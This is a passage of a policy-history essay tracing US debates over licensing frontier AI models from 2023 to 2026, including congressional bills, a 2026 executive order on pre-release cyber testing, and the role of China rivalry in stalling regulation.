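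Other kinds of AI legislation did no better, although a backlash against people who feared catastrophe should not have hurt bills about discrimination or scams. In *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, Marcus (2025) complained on the second anniversary of the May 2023 hearing that almost nothing discussed there had happened. He wrote that there was no national AI agency and no coherent federal response to AI scams or misinformation, and that discrimination in hiring was probably worse. Marcus had testified for an agency and was bitterly disappointed, so his account is selective, but the failures he listed went well beyond the proposals associated with safety advocates. A 2024 Senate bill on discrimination by algorithms also failed to become law, and in late 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union was still waiting for it to be reintroduced.

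These comparisons can't rule out a smaller effect. Without the firing, the April framework might have attracted eight sponsors instead of four, or its sponsors might have publicly called it a licensing plan. But if support had collapsed in November, there should have been clearer signs of it by the following spring.

### Altman, Hawley and Blumenthal in 2025

Altman testified to the Senate again on May 8, 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee, which Ted Cruz now chaired. The hearing was about beating China in AI. Altman asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S*). When Cruz asked how far ahead the United States was, Altman said it was hard to say, but "not a huge amount of time." Goldman noted that Altman's testimony largely left out safety, which his testimony two years earlier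 had mentioned dozens of times.

The contrast is partly due to the subject of the hearing and partly to OpenAI's growth. The company had just announced a program to build data centers around the world, and nearly a fifth of its staff worked in sales. Marcus thought Altman was simply good at telling people what they wanted to hear. He pointed out that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act while Altman was asking Congress for regulation.

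The board crisis could have contributed to this change from inside the company. Goldman wrote that by the summer of 2024, half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of AI had left, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman. A company with fewer such people might well ask for weaker rules. If so, the change would reflect who won at OpenAI, and could have happened without senators losing respect for safety advocates. Altman's position had also begun to soften before the firing.

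Hawley and Blumenthal, by contrast, kept working on legislation to address dangerous AI. In 2025 they introduced a bill that would have the Energy Department set up a program to test advanced AI and assess the risk of "adverse AI incidents." Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* lists several such incidents, including loss of control over a system and its use as a weapon by foreign adversaries. The bill's central proposal, a testing program in an existing department, was more modest than the licensing body proposed in 2023, though the Energy Department had been one of the options in the Romney framework.

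The two senators were still concerned about catastrophe. They named loss of control, the danger safety advocates talk about most, in their bill almost two years after those advocates had supposedly been discredited. Hawley also still preferred lawsuits. He cosponsored a bill by Richard Durbin that would make AI companies liable under product safety law, and told Roll Call that the corporations were "getting a great deal right now."

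The Senate sent the testing bill, which was milder than licensing, to the Commerce Committee, where it had to get past Cruz, the chairman. Cruz had condemned licensing in September 2023, before the crisis, and was now promoting a "light" approach, including a bill to let companies seek waivers from federal rules for up to ten years.

### Cyber capabilities and the order of June 2026

The next major change came after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026. The model was so good at finding security flaws in software that the company gave access only to selected partners. O'Brien reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chairman of the Federal Reserve, soon called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about it. The Trump administration, which had repealed many of Biden's AI rules within hours of taking office, then began to draft an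 order on government review of AI models before release. Some officials compared the plan to an "FDA for AI," an idea Marcus had put to the Senate in 2023.

Trump canceled the signing on May 21. According to Tech Policy Press, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, were among those who had pressed him overnight not to sign. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted." Trump told reporters he was protecting the country's lead over China.

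He signed a very similar order twelve days later. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to create a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models." Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The May draft had allowed 90 days.

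The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." The president declined to claim that power for his agencies under that section, but he did not ban licensing, and Congress could still create a license by law.

Warner welcomed the order but complained that the administration was only now restoring what it had "hastily dismantled" in its first year. Critics of licensing had different concerns. An analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute told O'Brien that giving one official so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" the process against companies it disliked. Adam Thierer, who had argued against licensing in 2023, called the arrangement's voluntary nature a "fiction."

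Events over the summer gave Thierer's remark some support. In late June, the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said officials were choosing which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the government approved private companies' releases. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described the change as a shift of power from technology companies to the government.

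In August, ARI, an advocacy group with its own plan for federal regulation, went further, stating in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria." The administration finished its testing framework that month but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By October, Conner (2026) was describing the arrangement in *The Many Open Questions* as a "de facto" licensing system.

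Whether that name is fair depends on what happens when a developer refuses. A company that could ignore the government without consequences would not effectively need a license. But if the administration can in practice stop a release, developers need its permission, whatever the order calls it. They would also lack the protections that a licensing law could provide, such as published standards and a right of appeal. Under ARI's plan, by contrast, an emergency order to halt a model would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court, and a judge would need substantial evidence of severe harm to uphold it.

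### A Senate power to block models

In September 2026, the Senate came closer to creating a legal power of refusal. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. The next day, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) gave the first details, citing Senate aides.

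The negotiators wanted to place a "duty of care" on the developers of the most capable models, requiring them to design those models to prevent catastrophes. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) added that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps. The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) noted that the senators had not settled how much power the government would get or who would run the safety tests, and that they had not published a text by mid-September.

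A power to block is weaker than a licensing requirement, because under the reported draft a developer could presumably go ahead unless officials said no. The difference would matter most if the regulator were understaffed, because delays would keep a product off the market under licensing but not under a power to block. Both systems include a power to refuse, which most of the proposals of 2023 and 2024 lacked.

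The negotiators were John Thune, by then the majority leader, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz. Thune and Klobuchar's bill of November 2023 had expressly denied the Commerce Department the power to stop a company from releasing a system because of its risk report. Cruz had been one of the sharpest critics of licensing. In 2026 he wrote on X that he was working with the other two on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. But he had canceled a committee session on AI legislation planned for before the August recess, so an agreement was far from certain.

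OpenAI was also asking for a federal law again. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argued that many parts of a safety system already existed, including government evaluations before deployment, voluntary commitments and laws in California, New York and Illinois. According to ARI, Google and Anthropic had also published plans. Google had opposed a separate AI agency in 2023. Its interest in a federal law for frontier models suggests that the industry's positions, like the senators', had changed as the technology developed.

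### The administration and China as rival causes

Trump's return to office explains much of what happened in 2025. He repealed Biden's rules at once. Marcus thought Republicans as a whole had become far more resistant to regulation than in 2023, so voices like Hawley's were "drowned out." But Trump's return can't explain why licensing failed to advance in 2024, when Biden was still president and Schumer led the Senate. Even in 2025, Republicans were divided. The Senate voted almost unanimously that summer to remove Cruz's proposed moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill.

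Competition with China has a longer history in this debate. Altman cited it as a danger of overregulation in May 2023, Rubio used it against licensing that September, and Rounds made a version of the argument in December. By 2025 it was the main subject of Altman's hearing, and in May 2026 it was Trump's stated reason for pulling the draft order. Because the argument appeared well before the board crisis and grew steadily afterwards, it is more likely than the firing to have been a lasting obstacle to licensing.

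Rivalry with China did not always work against regulation. Romney and his colleagues wanted licenses partly to keep foreign adversaries from misusing American models. Trump was still promising to stay ahead of China when he signed his order, which had a review period a third as long as the draft's. The rivalry seems to have made lawmakers and officials more wary of delay than of government control itself.

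Sacks's remark about "doomers" is the best later evidence for the backlash explanation. It suggests that distrust of safety advocates could still help stop a proposal two and a half years after the firing, if only for twelve days. Yet Cruz had attacked "doomsday AI scenarios" in almost the same terms in September 2023, before the board crisis. In 2026, Mythos's capabilities were also a competing influence on policy. Within weeks of learning about them, an administration that had thrown out its predecessor's rules was planning to review new models.
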